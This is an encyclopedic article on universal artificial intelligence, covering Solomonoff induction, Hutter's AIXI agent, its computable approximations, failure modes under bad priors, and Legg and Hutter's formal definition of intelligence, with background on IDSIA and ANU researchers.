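# IDSIA and the universal-AI theorists on superintelligence and its dangers

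## The researchers, their institutes and universal prediction

Universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI, is a mathematical theory of agents that perform well across every environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter, a German physicist turned computer scientist, began developing it in 2000 at IDSIA, a small research institute near Lugano in southern Switzerland, and later continued at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its central model is AIXI, an optimal agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but it is defined exactly, so mathematicians can prove things about how it would behave, including dangerous behaviour. Researchers therefore use it to study superintelligence, which is general intelligence far above the human level across nearly all tasks.

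Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group at IDSIA Hutter joined, designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Shane Legg, Hutter's doctoral student there, worked out a numerical measure of intelligence with him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. All of this work grew out of a theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

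### Lugano and Canberra

IDSIA is short for Istituto Dalle Molle di Studi sull'Intelligenza Artificiale. The Italian philanthropist Angelo Dalle Molle founded it in 1988 according to IDSIA, or in 1987 according to the Dalle Molle Foundation's *Angello Dalle Molle*. He wanted research free of university bureaucracy, though since 2000 the institute has had formal ties to the university in Lugano and to SUPSI, the regional university of applied sciences. Schmidhuber took his doctorate in Munich in 1991 and became a director of IDSIA in 1995, according to *Schmidhuber Jürgen*, a profile from ALaRI, another Lugano institute. Universal AI was one of his group's several interests. Schmidhuber (2006) listed it alongside recurrent neural networks and adaptive robotics in an advertisement for staff, *fyi -- research positions & postgraduate funding, Switzerland*.

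After a doctorate in particle physics, Hutter spent 1996 to 2000 at the company BrainLAB writing medical software, including planning tools for radiotherapy, as he recounts in *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*. At IDSIA he worked on a Swiss research grant that Schmidhuber held. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, gives the grant's title as "Unification of Universal Induction and Sequential Decision Theory", which is a fair description of AIXI.

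In 2002 Hutter advertised for a doctoral student with excellent mathematics and an interest in subjects including Solomonoff's theory. The post paid about 35,000 Swiss francs a year and involved no teaching. The institute was tiny, but Hutter's advertisement, *One PhD Student Position Available*, cited a *Business Week* survey that ranked it among the world's top ten AI laboratories. He hired Legg in 2003. Legg did nearly all of his doctoral research at IDSIA, and the University of Lugano accepted his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on 17 June that year. Schmidhuber was on the committee.

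Hutter left IDSIA for the Australian National University (ANU) in 2006, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, and Canberra became the second centre for work on the theory. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists papers from 2015 that he wrote with his student Jan Leike on whether AIXI is computable and on what goes wrong when a universal agent starts from bad assumptions. Students there were still writing theses on the theory in 2022, when Elliot Catt finished *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter moved to DeepMind in London in 2019, according to his *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, and remains an honorary professor at ANU.

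### A topic close to taboo

Legg meant his title to provoke. He wrote in 2008 that superintelligent machines were "almost taboo" among researchers, a subject for science fiction. He traced the embarrassment to the field's history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, had predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a person could. A decade of public failures followed, and funding agencies cut their support, in a period researchers call the AI winter. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, brought a brief revival in the early 1980s but then also disappointed. Some researchers stopped calling their work "artificial intelligence", and talk of human-level machines was frowned upon.

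This is one student's account, and he was arguing that his own neglected topic was important. Still, Hutter (2012) made much the same complaint four years later in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writing that most AI researchers avoided discussing intelligence at all.

The field had been embarrassed by its forecasts, and mathematics let researchers study superintelligent machines without predicting when they would arrive. A theorem about an ideal agent holds whether or not anyone ever builds one. Legg wanted to show that superintelligent machines could be studied scientifically, "even if just theoretically for now". He also thought researchers had avoided the more basic question of what intelligence is. Books on AI seldom gave it more than a few paragraphs, apparently because their writers found intelligence too hard to define, but Legg did not accept that the task was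 hopeless.

Schmidhuber argued that AI researchers had neglected the mathematics of prediction for decades, partly because its best methods are impossible to compute, and had relied instead on rules of thumb with no strong theory behind them.

Hutter made a definition of intelligence possible by treating it as the pursuit of goals. Creativity, learning, language and planning seem too varied for one formula, but *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* observes that most if not all aspects of intelligence amount to pursuing a goal, or more precisely to maximising some numerical score. A theory of goal-driven agents would then cover them all. The definition depends heavily on this step, and a reader who thinks that understanding something is more than succeeding at tasks which require it will object that the mathematics starts only after the disputed assumption has been made. The step does make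 the definition precise, since success at a task can be counted.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent and an environment exchange symbols. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, between 0 and 1 in Legg's version, and the agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible.

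Legg illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether they will show zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and each of the other guesses is right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If the coins are heavily biased, a different guess may be best, and the agent has to learn that from past rounds.

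Almost any task fits this framework, from playing chess to landing an aeroplane or writing a prize-winning novel. The environment's response may depend on the entire history of the interaction, whereas much of reinforcement learning assumes that only the present state matters. The designers have to convey everything they want from the agent through a single number, the reward.

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous without a time frame. Legg compares two agents. The first immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per cycle and sticks to it. The second explores for 90 cycles, averaging only 0.1, and then earns 1 per cycle. The first is ahead by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but their totals are equal at cycle 162, and after 1,000 cycles the second is ahead by 919 to 500. An agent's horizon is the number of future cycles of reward it takes into account, so an agent should settle for 0.5 if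 its horizon is under 162 cycles and explore if its horizon is longer.

Discounting is a smoother alternative to a sharp cut-off. It multiplies each reward by a fixed factor below one for every step of delay. In this case, exploring is the better choice once the factor exceeds about 0.991. Neither method determines which horizon is right, and Hutter listed the choice of horizon among the theory's open problems.

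### Programs as explanations

An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could plan by brute-force calculation. Otherwise, it must infer how the environment works from what it has observed. To do this, it needs a list of candidate explanations, which in universal AI are computer programs, and a way to rank them.

A Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program. Legg remarks that an ordinary computer would be equivalent to one if it had infinite memory and never broke down. A sequence of numbers is computable if some program prints it, and a probability distribution is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy.

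The theory ranks the candidates by length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. Hutter's example of a simple object is a string of one million ones, since a very short program prints it. A program for a random string of a million bits has to spell the string out, so the string's complexity is about a million bits. The digits of π look patternless and never end, but they are far closer to simple than to random. Legg estimates that a program for them needs to be only ten times as long as one that prints endless ones, or somewhat longer.

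An object's complexity depends on the chosen reference machine, because the same object may have a short program in one language and a longer one in another. This difference is limited, since any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program. Changing machines therefore shifts every complexity by at most the length of the translator, however long the object is. The shift hardly matters for an object of a billion bits, but it can dominate the measured complexity of a short one.

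### Solomonoff induction

Most people who see the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 expect 9 to come next, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits those four numbers equally well and gives 33 as the fifth. Legg uses this example to introduce two old principles. Epicurus held that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the data, which here includes the more complicated formula. William of Ockham taught that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. In its modern form, this means that the simplest consistent hypothesis is the most likely, so 9 is a better prediction than 33.

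Bayes' rule, named after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns such judgements into arithmetic. It starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a coin is double-headed, double-tailed or fair, with a prior of one third each, and lands heads four times in a row. The first head rules out the double-tailed coin. A fair coin had a 1 in 16 chance of producing that run and a double-headed coin was certain to, so the odds are now 16 to 1 in favour of double heads. The probability of heads on the fifth toss is an average over the two remaining hypotheses, weighted by their new probabilities, which is (16/17 × 1) + (1/17 × 1/2), or 33/34.

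The awkward part is the "one third each". Somebody has to choose the prior, and with infinitely many hypotheses equal shares are impossible. Solomonoff's proposal was a single prior for every problem. To predict the next bit of a sequence of zeros and ones:

1. List every program for the reference machine whose output begins with the data so far.
2. Give each of them a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits.
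3. Add up the weights of the programs that print a 1 next, and separately the weights of those that print a 0.
4. Divide each sum by the total of the two. The results are the probabilities of a 1 and of a 0.

The weight has a concrete meaning. If someone wrote a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of hitting on one particular program would halve with every extra bit of its length. Legg writes the total weight behind a string x as

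M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. These starting probabilities are the universal prior. All three ingredients are in the formula: no consistent program drops out of the sum, shorter ones count for more, and Bayes' rule does the updating.

In a simple case, only two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 15. Both reproduce the data perfectly, but the 10-bit program prints a 1 next and the 15-bit program prints a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the probability of a 1 is 32/33, about 97 per cent, and the probability of a 0 is 1/33. If a 0 then arrives, the shorter program is eliminated for good and the longer one has all the weight. Longer programs can also match a shorter one if there are enough of them. If 32 separate 15-bit programs had all printed a 0, a 0 and a 1 would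 have been equally likely.

In a real case, infinitely many programs fit the data, but most are long and have almost no weight. The two programs here differ in length by five bits, and a different reference machine could close that gap or reverse it. With very little data, the 97 per cent therefore depends partly on the choice of machine, which matters less as data accumulate.

Programs that print one fixed sequence are a clumsy way to describe a noisy source such as a tossed coin. In the 1970s Leonid Levin and others developed a second version, which Solomonoff had also suggested. It assigns weights to programs that compute probabilities instead of programs that print bits. The two versions never differ by more than a constant factor, and the main theorem is easier to see in Levin's.

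### What the convergence theorem guarantees

If a computable probability distribution generates the data, an ideal forecaster who knew that distribution would predict each bit with exactly the right probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method's forecasts converge to the ideal ones, even though the method isn't given the distribution. The expected squared difference between the two forecasts, summed over an infinite sequence of bits, is finite and at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the distribution.

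For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total error over all time is below 35. A gap of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so the method can be that far off on average at fewer than 3,500 steps, out of infinitely many. Those steps can come at any time. For a source that takes a billion bits to describe, the same formula allows hundreds of millions of units of error, which is still finite but leaves room for poor forecasts for a very long time.

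The proof relies on the true source being one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of 2 to the minus its complexity. The probability that the mixture gives to any stretch of data is therefore at least that weight times the probability the true source gives. If the mixture kept making serious mistakes, its probability for the data would eventually fall below this bound, so it cannot keep making them.

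Hutter strengthened the result at IDSIA. According to Schmidhuber, the universal predictor's losses exceed the ideal forecaster's by an amount on the order of the square root of the ideal forecaster's losses. If the ideal forecaster makes 10,000 errors because of unavoidable noise, the universal predictor makes on the order of a hundred more because of its ignorance of the source. If the source has no randomness, the universal predictor soon stops making errors.

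All this assumes that the source is computable. Schmidhuber defends this as about the weakest assumption one could make, since without it nobody could write down what the environment is. A tighter restriction is that the predictor only observes. Forecasting the planets' motion does not change it, so a wrong forecast does no harm beyond the step at which it occurs. An agent that acts can make a mistake it can never correct, and the guarantee does not carry over to that case unchanged.

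### Why nobody can run it

The difficulty is in the first step, listing the programs that reproduce the data. If we run them all, some will print the right bits, some will print wrong ones, and others will keep computing and print nothing. A program that is still computing may be stuck forever, or it may be about to finish the sequence correctly. Telling these cases apart is the halting problem, which Turing proved no general procedure can solve.

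In the two-program example, the 15-bit program may have already reproduced the data while the 10-bit one is still running. The provisional forecast is then a 0 with certainty. If the shorter program finishes tomorrow, the probability of a 0 falls to 3 per cent, and nobody can know today whether it will. More computing time can only raise the known total weight, so researchers can approach M(x) from below but never learn how close they are. Kolmogorov complexity can only be approached from above, because the length of any program that prints the object is an upper bound, and a shorter program may always turn up. In practice researchers estimate Kolmogorov complexity with file compressors.

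No computable predictor can predict every computable sequence. Given any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of the bit it predicts. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. Legg examined this limit in a chapter of his thesis. Some computable predictors can handle every sequence up to a given complexity, but they must be complex too, and beyond a certain level Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out proving that any particular algorithm is one of them. He took this as bad news for anyone hoping that a short, elegant program could be a very powerful general intelligence.

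Schmidhuber responded by changing what counts as simple. His Speed Prior favours data that a machine can compute quickly, because he reasoned that if some process computes the world, it probably has limited time too. This assumption is stronger than Solomonoff's, since it treats the data as the output of a deterministic program, but it allows a computer to make the predictions to any chosen accuracy.

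## AIXI, an optimal agent with unlimited computing power

Solomonoff's predictor takes in observations but does not act. Hutter turned it into an agent by combining it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain.

Legg starts his explanation with an agent that has an exact description of its environment. Before each action, this agent works through every possible future, weighs each one by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It performs perfectly, but only in that environment, which its designer had to know in advance. Hutter replaced the true probabilities with the universal prior, as Solomonoff had done for prediction. The result, AIXI, starts with no information about its environment and learns from experience. Its name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for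 the universal distribution.

### Reading the formula

An observation and the reward that comes with it are together called a percept. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice of action in cycle t as a single line. With a for an action, x for a percept and r for the reward in it, the line is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

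The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over, and m sets how far ahead the agent looks. The last sum runs over every program q that outputs the percepts x₁ to xₜ₊ₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of one possible future, a particular string of actions and percepts. The sum runs over all programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and would go on to produce that future. Each program has the same weight as in Solomonoff induction, but takes the agent's actions as an extra input. The weights don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would multiply every action's score by the same factor, so the agent would still choose the same action.

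The square bracket holds the total reward in that future, up to the horizon. Other versions of AIXI use discounting instead.

The alternating max and Σ represent planning. Each max picks the best action, and each Σ averages over the percepts that the environment might return, because the agent controls only its actions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*, Hutter compares this with chess. The classic method for chess assumes that the opponent always replies with the move that is worst for the player. AIXI instead averages over all replies, weighted by their probability, which covers hostile opponents, helpful ones and chance. The "arg max" at the front means that AIXI carries out only the first action of the best plan. It then receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

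Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's experience. The program for world A is 3 bits long and the program for world B is 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing about which world it is in. "Explore" gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

With a horizon of one cycle, exploring is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent stays. With a horizon of ten cycles, staying throughout earns 5. Exploring once shows the agent which world it is in. If exploring pays 0, the agent is in A and stays afterwards, for a total of 4.5. If it pays 1, the agent is in B and keeps exploring, for a total of 10. The expected total is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, so the agent explores. No fixed list of ten actions is worth more than 5. The extra 0.6 comes from choosing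 the second action after seeing the first percept, which is why the formula alternates max and Σ.

The two options have the same expected reward at a horizon of four cycles. An agent that always looked only three cycles ahead would stay forever, even in world B, where exploring yields twice as much reward. Staying never changes the probabilities, so the agent would repeat the same calculation in every cycle.

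AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It gathers information whenever it expects to gain more reward within its horizon than it gives up by doing so. Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that exploration is "directly baked in" and that AIXI has no parameters to adjust. However, someone must still choose the horizon and the reference machine, and both affect what the agent does.

### What Hutter proved

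Solomonoff's guarantee partly carries over to AIXI. Veness and colleagues show that, for any sequence of actions, the total expected squared error of the agent's predictions is at most about 0.69 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. The bound covers only the actions the agent takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns the value of its own behaviour but generally not that of the actions it does not take.

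Acting well is harder than predicting well, and Hutter illustrates this with two unmarked doors. One leads to "heaven", where rewards are plentiful, and the other to "hell", where the reward is always zero. The agent can't return from either. An agent that already knew the layout would choose heaven, but AIXI has to guess before it can learn which door is which. Every other general agent has the same problem, since one that always takes the left door will fail if the doors are swapped. No general agent can therefore match a fully informed one in every environment, so a useful definition of "optimal" has to set a lower standard.

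One definition of optimality uses average reward. If we weight every computable environment by the universal prior and average the expected reward over all of them, no agent has a higher average than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. This optimality follows almost directly from AIXI's formula, which maximises this average.

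Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which nobody would want AIXI to control, since a purpose-built system starts out with a good deal of knowledge about our world. That system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

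Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones. Take any agent, even one that always does nothing, and a rival that beats it in some environment. At some point the two must act differently. We can then write a short program for an environment that leads both agents to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like the first and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it does not match or beat the first agent in every environment. The same construction works against every rival. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended the proof to agents that choose their actions partly at random. Because even an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal, the property is no evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

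Hutter's more informative theorem concerns environments in which an agent can learn to act optimally. If any single agent's performance approaches the best possible in every environment in a class, then so does the performance of a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are limited to that class. In a chapter of his thesis, Legg worked out which classes meet this condition. Sequence prediction does, because a wrong guess has no lasting effect. So do ergodic Markov decision processes, environments where the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and where the agent can always get back to any state. The agent can therefore try every action repeatedly until its estimates are accurate. Its horizon must also keep growing, so that the benefits of learning eventually outweigh the time spent on it.

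The class of all computable environments does not qualify, because it contains the two doors. Hutter says the real world isn't ergodic, because one second of inattention while driving a fast car can ruin the rest of a person's life. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. The agent might need a thousand cycles or longer than the age of the universe, and Hutter says he doesn't know whether fast convergence is merely hard to prove or fails to happen. Legg reports that fast convergence is provably impossible in some settings.

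### How a bad prior can stop AIXI from learning

A small change to the two-world example removes the benefit of a long horizon. Suppose exploring in world A now leads to hell, where every later reward is also 0, while world B is unchanged. Over ten cycles, exploring is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and staying is worth 5. Over a thousand cycles, the values are 200 and 500. The agent therefore stays forever, whatever its horizon. If B is the real world, the agent gets half the reward it could have and never learns that exploring would have been better.

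In pure prediction, data would correct this mistake, but here the agent's caution keeps it from getting that data. The starting probabilities depend on the reference machine. On a machine where A took 5 bits and B took 3, exploring would be worth 0.8 per cycle and the agent would explore at once.

Leike and Hutter proved that this can happen to AIXI itself, in an extreme form. They take any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. They call this a dogmatic prior. It works as follows:

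1. Define an environment that behaves just as the ordinary universal prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first deviation, it pays 0 forever.
2. Give this environment a very high starting probability, say 99 per cent, and leave about 1 per cent for the ordinary universal prior.
3. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, because it pays nothing in the punishing environment.
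4. The agent therefore obeys as long as obeying is worth more than 0.01.

While AIXI obeys the policy, it sees no evidence against the threat, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior predict the same percepts until it deviates. The 99 per cent probability it gives the threat therefore never falls. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so will AIXI, which is worse than tossing a coin. A very short horizon prevents this failure, because an agent that cares only about the next reward is not deterred by later punishment.

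A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a fixed lifetime. It uses a reference machine that scrambles the agent's actions, so that they don't affect the percepts the agent expects during its life. AIXI then calculates that every policy is equally good, and its behaviour depends entirely on the designer's tie-breaking rule.

Changing the reference machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors, but the choice of machine can determine everything AIXI does. For the dogmatic prior above, a seven-bit translator is enough to run the original machine's programs on the new one. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" and that it had no remaining optimality result that was both non-trivial and independent of the choice of machine.

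Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their examples unnatural. But ruling such machines out would require a definition of a natural machine, and no satisfactory one exists. One could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. The two-world example also shows that the problem can arise without a malicious designer, because an agent can get stuck when a discouraging explanation happens to be two bits shorter than an encouraging one.

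AIXI may never discover a better way to act, so Hutter's student Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that explores more. Its average performance converges to the optimum on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right goal, because BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the criterion by getting trapped in a "hell" where every action earns a reward of 0, since anything it does there is optimal.

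### Versions a computer can run

AIXI is incomputable because it uses Solomonoff induction, which is incomputable. The planning is computable but very slow, since the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon.

AIXItl was Hutter's first computable version of AIXI. In each cycle it runs every program shorter than l bits for at most t steps, and picks the output with the highest provable lower bound on its value. The proofs prevent a program from being chosen because it overestimates the reward its plan would earn. There are about 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, so running them all is infeasible even for a modest l. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter described AIXItl as "way beyond any resources anybody will ever have".

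Veness and colleagues gave up some generality to get a program that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced both halves of AIXI:

- For learning, they used context tree weighting, a method from data compression. It predicts each bit from the most recent ones, up to 96 in their tests, and averages over a huge number of possible prediction rules with more weight on the simpler ones.
- For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from programs that play the board game Go. To play near-optimally, it had to sample between 250 and 25,000 possible futures per decision, depending on the task, and it concentrates on the promising ones.

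They tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. In the tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen, which takes away 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. A good player listens several times before choosing, so the agent has to learn to give up a few points for information.

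| Task | Cycles of experience for near-optimal play | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The hardest task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only the walls next to it, ghosts and food in its direct line of sight, and a rough signal of food nearby. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts when they were vulnerable after it ate a power pill. On the other eight tasks, it did at least as well as two other learning programs, although one of them could not run on noughts and crosses.

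These results show that one general design can learn several different games, but they are much weaker evidence about AIXI. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. Unlike AIXI, the agent also didn't explore automatically. It could look only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, which is usually too short a time for new information to make up for the reward lost in getting it. The researchers therefore made it act at random for much of its training.

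### A universal agent without a model of the world

AIXI and the universal agents that followed it are model-based, meaning they predict what the environment will do and use those predictions to plan. Much practical reinforcement learning is model-free. The program learns directly which actions lead to high reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

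In each cycle, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward that would follow each available action and takes the action with the highest predicted total. In a small fixed share of cycles, it acts at random instead. Like AIXI, it uses universal induction, but over future reward totals rather than environments. The total reward for the next hundred cycles is unknown until those cycles are over. Kim and Lee solve this by adding past totals to the history at intervals long enough for each one to be complete.

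Their main theorem shows that, for any tolerance, however small, AIQI can be configured so that the gap between its expected reward and the best achievable one eventually stays within that tolerance, with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that AIXI, like every other agent that never acts at random, cannot achieve this if the tolerance is below a quarter of the maximum reward.

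The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the correct one. This condition is hard to meet because the correct hypothesis depends on how AIQI itself will behave, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. The theorem therefore describes another ideal agent rather than a practical algorithm.

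The theorem also does not guarantee that AIQI is safe in a world with traps. It compares the agent's reward with the best it could still get from its current situation, so an agent in a trap it cannot escape counts as optimal. An agent that keeps taking random actions will eventually take any fatal action that remains available. AIQI is also weaker than AIXI when it has to learn from a record of another agent's behaviour. It may then pick the action that worked best for that agent, even when a better plan is possible. AIXI finds the better plan whenever any agent could.

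### Does an agent nobody can build matter?

One objection to AIXI is that it ignores the central problem of intelligence. Some researchers think that intelligence consists in making good use of the limited time and memory that real minds and machines have. An agent that can consider every program doesn't need shortcuts, judgement or a sense of what is worth thinking about. If they are right, a theory of AIXI could be correct and still be of no use to engineers.

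Hutter concedes part of this, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIXI is "completely useless from a practical point of view". He said a good definition of intelligence that included limited resources would be better than his, but nobody had found a halfway satisfactory one. He defends AIXI as an exact upper limit that researchers can analyse and approximate. He compares it to the theory of perfect play in chess, which is also impossible to carry out in full but which chess programs approximate. He also cites energy, which was a mysterious idea until physicists defined it formally.

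History so far supports the critics on engineering. Legg wrote in 2008 that the practical methods people had derived from the theory were "a mere shadow" of it. Eighteen years later, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it with thermodynamics, which sets limits on every engine without showing how to build one.

Hutter's reply is stronger for some theorems than for others. Results about what no agent can do also apply to real machines. The two-door argument doesn't assume unlimited computing, so engineering cannot produce a general agent that avoids every trap it has had no chance to learn about. Results about what AIXI achieves don't automatically apply to real machines, which may lack the computing power those results rely on. To judge whether a claim about dangerous behaviour applies to real machines, it helps to check whether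 its proof needs unlimited computing or only an agent that is good at maximising reward.

Leike and Hutter's work raises another problem for the idea of an upper limit. Each reference machine has its own AIXI, and the best agent for one machine can be close to the worst by another's standard. In the interview, which he gave after moving to DeepMind, Hutter nevertheless said he had proved that AIXI is the most intelligent agent anybody could build, but this is true only relative to a chosen reference machine.

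### AIXI and large language models

Large language models learn to predict the next fragment of text in enormous collections of writing. The more accurate a model's predictions are, the fewer bits it takes to compress the text with them. Solomonoff induction is the ideal form of such compression, so Genewein and colleagues argue that this training can be seen as approximating it with limited resources. Search and planning added to the predictor would then resemble the rest of AIXI.

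They warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no data, so its counterpart is the model's design together with its training procedure. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data. Even then, the language model might do better on a particular set of tests because it is more specialised, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the tests became broader.

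Language models resemble AIXI less in planning than in prediction. Developers usually train a language model on text and then use reinforcement learning to make it a better agent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, observe that this second stage typically uses the predictor only as a starting point. Further training then reinforces whatever earned reward in the past. AIXI keeps its predictor and uses it to look ahead before every action. AIQI narrows this gap in theory because it can become nearly optimal without explicit planning.

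AIXI predicts only percepts and treats its own actions as free choices. Language models also predict actions, because their training text is full of people doing things. Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, extended the theory to agents that predict their own actions, and they regard these as a better model of today's AI agents than AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues think the parallel gives some reason to expect that current methods could reach superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical barrier, but they call the argument incomplete and inconclusive. They say present models are weak at learning continuously, handling very long contexts and planning reliably. They also leave open how far reinforcement learning already teaches language models to plan internally.

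## A numerical definition of intelligence and superintelligence

Hutter's theory already included a ranking of agents by their average reward over all computable environments, with AIXI at the top. But because the ranking was designed to put AIXI first, AIXI's place at the top was no evidence that the ranking measured intelligence. Legg therefore started instead from what people mean by "intelligence" and turned that into mathematics step by step.

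### From many definitions to one

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into the largest collection they knew of. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which sets out their measure, reviews about thirty of these definitions. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed good judgement and adapting to circumstances. The American psychologist Robert Sternberg emphasised skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life.

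Most of the definitions describe someone who deals with an outside world and succeeds at something in it. They also emphasise learning, which implies that the world is partly unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter combined these features in the working definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Other definitions of intelligence list abilities. One signed by 52 experts includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter saw no need for such a list, since an agent that lacked one of these abilities would do badly in some environments. Without a list, their definition also allows for abilities that no human has.

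Legg and Hutter also left efficiency out of their definition. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time. They replied that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

### The formula

To make the definition exact, Legg and Hutter first needed a way to give the agent a goal. An examiner can explain a test to a person but not to a dog, and a machine may not understand language either. Dog trainers solve the problem with treats, and Legg and Hutter used reward in the same way. The drawback is that an agent may score low either because it couldn't do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

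They also had to decide how much weight to give early rewards relative to later ones. Each choice of horizon or discount factor would have produced a different measure of intelligence. They avoided the choice by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

Their example is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom in cycle k receives 2^(−k−4). An agent that climbs in cycle k receives nothing, then slides down in cycle k+1 and receives 2^(−(k+1)). Always resting earns a total of 1/16. Climbing in every odd cycle and sliding in every even one earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3. An agent that cares only about the next reward will rest, so it gets a lower score for being short-sighted, without anyone having set a horizon.

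The "wide range of environments" became every computable environment that meets this condition. Legg and Hutter weighted them as the universal prior does, halving the weight with each extra bit of complexity. The result is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect there. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the agent's universal intelligence.

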